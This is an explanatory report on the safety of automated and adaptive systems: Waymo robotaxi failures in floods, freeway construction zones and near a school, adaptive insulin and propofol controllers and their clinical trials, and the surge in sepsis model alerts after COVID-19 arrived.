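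A pause protects a fleet only if the warning comes early enough for the cars to get off the road. If trips last 20 minutes and start at evenly spread times, half of the cars carrying passengers when the company stops taking bookings will still be carrying them ten minutes later. Empty cars also have to reach a depot or a safe parking place through the same traffic and rain. The forecast on 23 November left days for this, but the Atlanta storm left no time.

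Pausing service earlier also means more unnecessary pauses. Suppose a city has 100 forecasts of heavy rain a year, and five of them are followed by floods. A company that stops for all 100 avoids every flood but loses 95 days of service unnecessarily. If it stops only for the 20 worst forecasts, and these include four of the five floods, it loses only 16 days unnecessarily but has its whole fleet on the road during the fifth flood. Better forecasts would improve this trade-off, as would cars that could recognise deep water and turn back in time. Until cars can do that, some of the caution of worst-case design will remain, in the form of days without service.

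### Closed freeway lanes

Remote staff can help only if a car sends them a request. During the outage, cars sent too many requests. On the freeways, some cars drove into closed lanes, apparently without detecting that they needed help. NHTSA (2026) attributes the incidents behind the June recall to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

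This kind of backup is even less effective at high speed. A car at 25 m/s travels 750 m in the 30 seconds a staff member might need to answer. It could stop and wait on a city street, but stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous. The car therefore has to recognise most closures early and without help.

Human backup prevents an error only if the car asks for help, the answer comes in time and the answer is right, so the chance that it works is roughly the product of those three chances. If a car asks for help at 90 out of 100 confusing places, 95% of the answers come in time and 98% of those are correct, staff protect it in about 84 cases. If a surge of requests cuts the share of timely answers to about 50%, they protect it in about 44. Adding staff can make more answers timely, but it does nothing for the ten places where the car never asks, and little to prevent wrong answers like the one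 that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin.

TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* cites the documents for Waymo's November recalls and reports eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or 11 in 40 days. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two incidents. Three Waymos entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways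 As Mishaps Stack Up* dates the incidents to 5 and 6 November.

The Burlingame incident involved three cars. If each had a 1% chance of misreading a closure, independently of the others, all three would misread it only once in a million times. But the cars run the same software and approach the same cones from the same direction, so when one is wrong, the next probably will be too. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on one day in May fit this pattern. The similarity can also help a fleet if the first mistake closes the lane on every other car's map, much as Waymo can now mark a blacked-out district. That requires the first car, or someone watching it, to detect the mistake.

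The restriction stays in force until Waymo gives the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. This revision must therefore pass an outside check, which was not required before the release of the school-bus fix or the June update. Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway trips, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

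Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one over police hand signals and the other over closed freeway lanes. The first followed a collision on 8 May, in which the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had detected the signal correctly but did not remember it and keep waiting, as a human driver would, so better sensors alone would not have solved the problem. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. It had no permanent repair for the closed-lane problem when it filed that recall, and kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

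### The child struck near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety driver struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, during normal drop-off hours. The child, who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

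NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and the National Transportation Safety Board is conducting its own. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for that place and time, including whether it kept to posted speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. Reuters still listed both investigations as open in November, so there is no official finding yet on whether the car did anything wrong.

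The investigation concerns detection that begins before any child is visible. A car that treats drop-off time as a separate condition can slow down in advance. Suppose a child steps out 8 m ahead of a car that needs half a second to respond and brakes on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, as in the earlier braking example. At 25 km/h, the car stops about a metre short. At 40 km/h, it hits the child at about 34 km/h, even though its sensors and brakes work equally well. These are not the speeds in Santa Monica, but they illustrate why NHTSA is asking about the car's intended behaviour near schools as well as its reaction to the child.

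Remote staff could not have helped, because at 40 km/h the event lasts less than a second. Human backup would have to come earlier, from someone who marks streets around schools for slow driving at certain hours. Road crews and weather offices provide similar information about closures and floods, but double-parked cars rarely appear in official notices.

### What a crash average can hide

Waymo's defence against these incidents is its strong average safety record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it, and its estimate for serious injuries is less certain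 than its estimate for minor crashes because serious crashes are rare. Waymo itself later reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a figure Scripps News repeats.

Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data. The number of crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, according to the newspaper's *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), but the company had also put more cars on the road. The rate is the fairer measure of how well the cars drive, though a city's emergency services have to deal with the total number of crashes.

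A crash rate over all miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions, as the overall error rate did in the school-bus example. The following table uses invented crash rates per million miles, with one mile in 10,000 flooded.

| Conditions | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 10 | 1 |
| Flooded roads | 100 | 1,000 |
| All roads together | 10.0 | 1.1 |

In this example, the robotaxis have 89% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but they are ten times as likely to crash on a flooded road. The overall figure shows that they clearly reduce the number of crashes in a city over a year. The flooded-road figure, which favors human drivers, is the right one for deciding whether to keep the robotaxis running during a storm.

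Published comparisons contain little information about that second row. Kusano and colleagues' data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo began driving passengers on California's freeways and before all the events described here. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether the cars handle closed freeway lanes better or worse than people do.

Collecting the missing evidence would take a long time. If human drivers crash 100 times per million flooded miles, a fleet has to drive about 30,000 flooded miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. If one mile in 10,000 is flooded, that takes 300 million miles of driving in total, or almost three years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025. Pausing for every storm is safer, but a company that does so never drives those flooded miles, so its cars will still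 be largely untested when a storm arrives without a warning. Pausing also makes the cars look slightly better against human drivers, whose crashes in storms stay in the benchmark.

A crash rate also misses many of the failures, including the 11 freeway events and the stops during the outage, because nothing collided. Yet a car in a closed lane can kill a road worker, and a blocked intersection can delay a fire engine. In June, CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle easily, Scripps News reports. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the vast majority of rides are uneventful. Both statements can be true, because hundreds of incidents are a tiny share of half a million trips a week. But without a count of how often human drivers do the same things, nobody can say whether robotaxis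 or human drivers are worse.

Tesla's record is even harder to interpret. The company claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025. But the number of its automated vehicles registered in Texas grew from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio, so most of that fleet has been there for less than six months. A clean record over so short a time could reflect very good driving, or it could mean that the fleet has not yet encountered a flood or citywide blackout.

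## Whether a controller can adapt safely to a patient

An insulin pump has to keep working whatever happens to its user, whereas a robotaxi company can suspend its service during a storm. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and can become dangerously ill within hours if the pump stops. The amount they need changes with exercise, illness, growth and diet, so a controller that adjusts to these changes could help them a great deal. But it can learn about the changes only from the patient's response to its doses, so a wrong dose given while it is learning harms the patient.

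### A dose that nobody can take back

In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a dosing rule calculates a dose from these readings, and a pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube. In CamAPS FX, a smartphone app that runs such a system, the rule adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes, according to *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*.

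Even with these frequent adjustments, the policy is adaptive only if it also revises the numbers in its dosing formula, such as the correction factor.

Suppose the rule uses a correction factor of 50, meaning that one unit of insulin should lower glucose by 50 mg/dL. A patient has a reading of 180 mg/dL and a target of 110, so the rule gives 1.4 units. But the patient went for a long run that afternoon, and exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin for many hours. If the run has doubled the patient's sensitivity, the dose lowers glucose by 140 mg/dL instead of 70, leaving it at 40. Doctors consider anything below 54 clinically significant, and at 40 a person may become confused or pass out.

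Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. The table below shows how much of a dose has taken effect at each time, using invented but plausible figures.

| Time after the dose | Share of effect so far | Glucose the rule expects (mg/dL) | Actual glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 177 | 173 |
| 1 hour | 20% | 166 | 152 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 145 | 110 |
| 3 hours | 80% | 124 | 68 |
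| 5 hours | 100% | 110 | 40 |

After half an hour, the actual glucose is about 4 mg/dL below the expected value, a difference smaller than the sensor's usual error. After two hours, the patient is exactly on target, but half the insulin has yet to act.

The pump cannot remove insulin from the body. It can stop the background supply, which normally offsets the glucose that the liver releases, but stopping it takes effect with the same delay. If the background rate is 0.6 units an hour and the pump stops it at the two-hour mark, glucose an hour later is less than 5 mg/dL higher than it would have been. The benefit grows after that, so a system can make the low much shallower if it forecasts the fall, but helps less if it waits for a low reading. Eating sugar works faster, but the person has to be awake and notice the problem.

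A designer who plans for the worst case would halve the dose to 0.7 units. The patient's glucose then ends at 110 mg/dL after the run and 145 on an ordinary day, both within the usual target range of 70 to 180. If illness halves the effect of insulin, the smaller dose leaves glucose at about 163. One such reading does little harm, but years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

### How fast a controller should learn

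After the low, an adaptive controller could estimate that one unit now lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL and give 0.7 units next time. That dose is right if the change lasts, as it might when a patient stops taking steroid tablets, which make insulin less effective. If the run was the only cause, the next day's dose is too small and leaves glucose at 145 mg/dL, which is fairly harmless.

The opposite mistake, adapting to a temporary change, is dangerous. Suppose a day of fever halves the effect of insulin, so that 1.4 units lower glucose by only 35 mg/dL. A controller that adapts to this will give 2.8 units the next time glucose reaches 180 mg/dL. If the fever has passed by then, the patient's glucose will fall to 40. A fixed rule would have given the correct 1.4 units, so the adaptation caused the low glucose.

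Slower learning prevents this. If the controller moves only a tenth of the way towards each new value, a day of fever changes its estimate from 50 to 47.5, and the next dose leaves the patient at a safe 106. But the controller also responds more slowly to a lasting change. If sensitivity doubles permanently and the patient needs one correction a day, the first dose leaves the patient at 40 and the next three at 53, 62 and 70. No single learning speed suits both the fever and the lasting change, and the controller cannot distinguish them from one reading.

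A designer can make the controller quick to reduce doses and slow to increase them, which prevents most lows but leaves the patient with too little insulin. After one run, the controller would adopt the value of 100 at once and then return towards 50 by a tenth of the remaining difference each day. A week later, its estimate would still be 74, so it would give about a third less insulin than the patient needed, and someone who ran every weekend would never get the full dose.

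The amount of data also limits how fast a controller can learn. Suppose meals, sensor error and other influences typically shift the result of a dose by 30 mg/dL in either direction. If the patient's sensitivity to insulin doubles, each dose lowers glucose by an extra 70 mg/dL. The controller can detect this after one or two doses, but by then the patient has already had low blood sugar. A 25% rise in sensitivity adds only 17.5 mg/dL to the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the controller would need about 18 comparable doses, or more than two weeks at one a day.

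Food can make the data misleading as well as noisy. Suppose the patient takes the 1.4 units and then eats a biscuit with 10 g of carbohydrate, which raises glucose by 50 mg/dL. Glucose ends at 160 instead of 110. A controller that has no record of the biscuit calculates that one unit lowers glucose by only 14 mg/dL, and its next dose would be 4.9 units, three and a half times the right amount. Rohrs's adaptive controller failed for a similar reason, because its data fitted both good and dangerous settings. Averaging over many days and capping the correction factor both reduce the risk, and a maker could set such caps in a predetermined change control plan.

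### Self-adjusting devices in trials

Commercial systems differ in how much they adjust themselves. CamAPS FX starts from the user's weight and total daily insulin. It calculates the user's sensitivity to insulin and how long it stays active, and revises both when necessary, as *Closed-loop therapy* explains. It also learns patterns across the day and at different mealtimes. The MiniMed 780G and Omnipod 5 update their dosing from recent insulin use, while Control-IQ relies mainly on settings that the user and clinic enter.

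*Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (2025) combined 37 randomised trials of seven systems in people with type 1 diabetes. The table shows time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Average age in the trial | All systems | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
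| Under 18 | 64.1% | MiniMed 780G, 59.3% (49.6–69.1) | Control-IQ, 68.0% (65.8–70.3) |
| 18 or over | 70.8% | Omnipod 5, 63.1% (59.4–66.8) | MiniMed 780G, 74.4% (69.7–79.1) |

These results do not show whether self-adjustment helps or harms patients. The MiniMed 780G had the lowest figure in the younger group and the highest in the older one, so the participants probably mattered at least as much as the device. The trials also compared each system with other insulin treatments. None compared the same system with and without self-adjustment, which would test adaptation directly.

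### Meals, exercise and illness

Most systems still depend on the user to announce meals, because insulin given only after glucose rises acts too late for the meal. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes detecting unannounced meals as one of the hardest remaining problems. Users forget to announce meals or misjudge the carbohydrate in them, and some stop announcing them altogether.

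*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews two trials in which people stopped on purpose. Both used AndroidAPS, open-source software that people with diabetes helped to develop. It responds to an unexpected rise in glucose with a series of small extra doses and can cut delivery again when the rise ends. One author is affiliated with OpenAPS, the project that developed the algorithm.

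In the CLOSE-IT trial, adults announced their meals for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue or stop announcing meals for another 12 weeks. Those who continued spent 69% of the time in the target glucose range, and those who stopped spent 66%. After adjustment, stopping reduced time in range by 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, and the 95% confidence interval allowed for a loss of up to 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half. These preliminary results met the trial's criterion for showing that stopping was not unacceptably worse. People on low-carbohydrate diets did not take part.

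The Pancreas4ALL trial was much smaller. Sixteen adolescents at a residential camp spent three days entering exact carbohydrates, three days giving a rough meal size, and three days not announcing meals at all. Time in range was between 80% and 83% in every mode, and there were no serious adverse events. The trial used a locked version of the software, so the result fits the view that a fixed design can cope with a change in behaviour if its inputs quickly reflect the effect of that change. But three days in each mode at a camp are little evidence of how the system would perform over months of ordinary life.

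Neither result means that users of any pump can safely stop announcing their meals. Lal and colleagues report that several commercial systems had difficulty with unannounced meals in pilot trials. As of January 2026, no manufacturer had regulatory clearance for a system designed to work without announcements.

Exercise is harder to handle than a meal because the pump needs to act before the exercise starts. In the earlier table, most of a dose takes effect more than an hour after delivery, so insulin delivered before a run is still acting during it. According to Lal and colleagues, even users of systems that need no meal announcements generally have to report exercise and other sudden changes in their insulin needs. Illness usually raises those needs, but someone who is vomiting and cannot eat may also be at risk of low blood sugar.

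A button can give the controller information it cannot work out from glucose readings. CamAPS HX, a version of the Cambridge system that needs no meal announcements, has "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions that strengthen or weaken its dosing for a while. A user who presses "Ease Off" before a run tells the system that the change is temporary, so the system could also leave data from that period out of its longer-term estimates. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a crossover trial in which 24 adolescents used the system for eight weeks and their usual pump for another eight. The researchers told them not to use the two functions routinely.

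*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) reports a crossover trial of CamAPS HX in sicker patients, 26 adults who needed dialysis, with 20 days on each treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% of the time with conventional insulin therapy. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose with the system. One patient had a severe episode of low glucose during the period on the system, while the algorithm was not operating. A backup therefore has to be safe for a patient who may have come to rely on automatic dosing.

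### Human trials of learned insulin dosing

Reinforcement learning normally requires trial and error, which would be unacceptable on patients receiving insulin. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a patient model from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and used it in place of real patients to train a dosing policy. They also trained the policy to imitate doctors' doses, which kept it within a reasonable range.

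The researchers first compared the policy's advice with that of 15 doctors. The policy's doses differed from those chosen by an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. The researchers then used the policy to treat 16 patients, whose average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL without any severe lows. The trial had no control group, and glucose often improves when hospital staff supervise a patient's meals and medicines, so the policy may not have caused all of the fall.

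Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a larger trial that did have a control group. They randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to five days of insulin dosing by an AI system or by senior specialists. They do not describe the system as reinforcement learning. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the specialists. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse with the system to 8 points better, so the system was at least not much worse. No patient in either group had severely low blood sugar.

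The trial excluded patients with severe infections and those who had surgery during their stay, and it did not cover patients on steroids. These are some of the people whose insulin needs change fastest. Doctors also reviewed each day's recommendations before giving the insulin. The trial is good evidence for supervised dosing of fairly stable patients, but it doesn't show that the system could follow a sudden change by itself.

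*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (2025) evaluates a policy for a less stable group of patients, but only using past records and reviews by clinicians. The policy learned from the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated score beat the clinicians' by 1.29 points in internal testing, but by only 0.39 points, about 70% less, in a separate set of patients.

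### A learned controller for propofol

Propofol, an anaesthetic given into a vein, acts much faster than insulin delivered under the skin. Its effect peaks after about three minutes, but a controller still cannot take back a dose. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) tested a learned propofol controller in 15 healthy volunteers. A monitor converted each volunteer's brain activity into the bispectral index, a number near 100 when a person is awake and 0 when the monitor detects no brain activity. The controller had to hold the index at 40 or 60.

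The controller learned entirely beforehand, on a simulated 75 kg young man. It tried different doses and lost points in proportion to how far the index was from its target. Training took 50 million simulated sessions of 5,000 seconds each, or about 7,900 years of anaesthesia. A desktop computer ran these in about a week, but no controller could collect that much experience from patients. In the simulation, the speed at which the drug reached the brain also varied by up to 25%, so the controller had to learn to handle different responses.

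The policy stayed fixed during use. Every five seconds, it chose one of 15 infusion rates based on how far the index was from the target and whether the gap was growing. If a volunteer was unusually resistant to propofol, the index stayed too high and the same policy gave more of the drug. Moore and colleagues preferred a fixed policy partly because it was easier to get approved for human testing.

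Each volunteer spent about half an hour at each target and received an electrical stimulus to the thigh to imitate the pain of surgery. The goal was to keep the index within five points of the target at least 80% of the time. The paper's summary gives a median of 85.5%, but its figures for individual volunteers have a median of only 76.1%, with no explanation for the difference. At the deeper target, only two of the 15 individual figures reached 80%. The controller compensated for differences between volunteers, but it is unclear whether it met the goal.

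Natural sleep caused an unexpected problem. When staff raised the target from 40 to 60, the controller stopped the drug to let the index rise. Five of the eight volunteers then seem to have fallen asleep, which also lowers the index. In one of them, the index stayed near 40 for ten minutes, although a model of the drug predicted a level close to that of someone awake. Staff woke the volunteer by speaking to them and shaking their shoulder.

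The fixed policy did no harm here, because it kept the drug off while the index was too low. An adaptive controller might have estimated that the volunteer had become extremely sensitive to propofol and given too little after they woke. Such a mistake could let a patient become aware during surgery.

None of the volunteers had surgery, and Moore and colleagues warned that they could not draw strong conclusions without tests in real operations. Schamberg, Badgeley and Brown later replaced the controller's table of doses with a neural network, but tested it only in simulation (*Controlling Level of Unconsciousness by Titrating Propofol with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

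### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software to warn staff of it early. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score and alerts staff if the score is high enough. Unlike a pump, it does not treat patients, so a hospital can switch it off without stopping anyone's treatment.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

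The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer low-risk patients. But the cancellations cannot explain the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would still have produced only the original 953, or 14% of 6,634. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from a change in how patients scored.

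The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported a number of alerts that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever becoming a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis is concept drift, whereas a rise in the number of patients with fever would be covariate shift. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy and leave open whether the extra alerts were correct. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably comes from the papers' aims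 rather than from a disagreement about the event.

Staff can get more alerts than they can handle even when the alerts are accurate, and most sepsis alerts are false in ordinary times. A model tested in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gave six false alerts for every true one and missed 38% of cases. If the number of alerts per nurse doubles, staff may respond more slowly even to true alerts.

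Switching alerts off could also harm patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. Other improvements in care may explain part of that difference, and emergency departments differ from wards. Still, Michigan faced a risk either way, and nobody has measured whether patients there did better or worse without the alerts.

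### Monitoring drift and clinicians' behaviour

Counting the patients who triggered sepsis alerts could have revealed the change a little earlier. In the nine weekly figures up to and including the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9% to 10% of patients triggered an alert each day. The share then rose to 11%, 15% and 21%. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the third week after the first case, perhaps a week before Michigan acted. It would not have required knowing who had sepsis, but it could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong.

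*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) studies this kind of warning, using shifts in patient data as an early sign that a model's performance may change. This is useful because the outcomes needed to measure accuracy often become known only later. But detecting a shift does not correct the model. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which used more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital, points out that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change. The researchers could therefore correct their models only in retrospect.

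Slow drift does not produce such a jump. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010. Using a method designed to adapt the model to newer patients led to about as many missed cases as ordinary retraining on data up to 2016.

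Clinicians' behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Finlayson and colleagues note that when hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, they recorded more sepsis diagnoses. A model that retrains on such records may learn the hospital's billing habits. Patients' behaviour can change too, as when a celebrity's diagnosis leads people with few or no symptoms to seek tests.

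*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) warns that the tool itself can also change what clinicians do. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients would develop sepsis without treatment. An alert leads doctors to treat them early, and only 10 develop it. If the model is retrained on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will estimate the risk for such patients at 10%. It may then stop sending the alerts, and cases would go back up to 40.

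Doctors may also rely on a tool so much that they check it less carefully. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography system that made radiologists worse at detecting disease. In Ying and colleagues' trial, doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 insulin recommendations, or 98.9%. The trial's good results suggest that most of the advice was sound, but the acceptance rate does not show that the doctors would have caught a dangerous dose. A hospital could test this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into a simulated ward round and counting how many the doctors reject.
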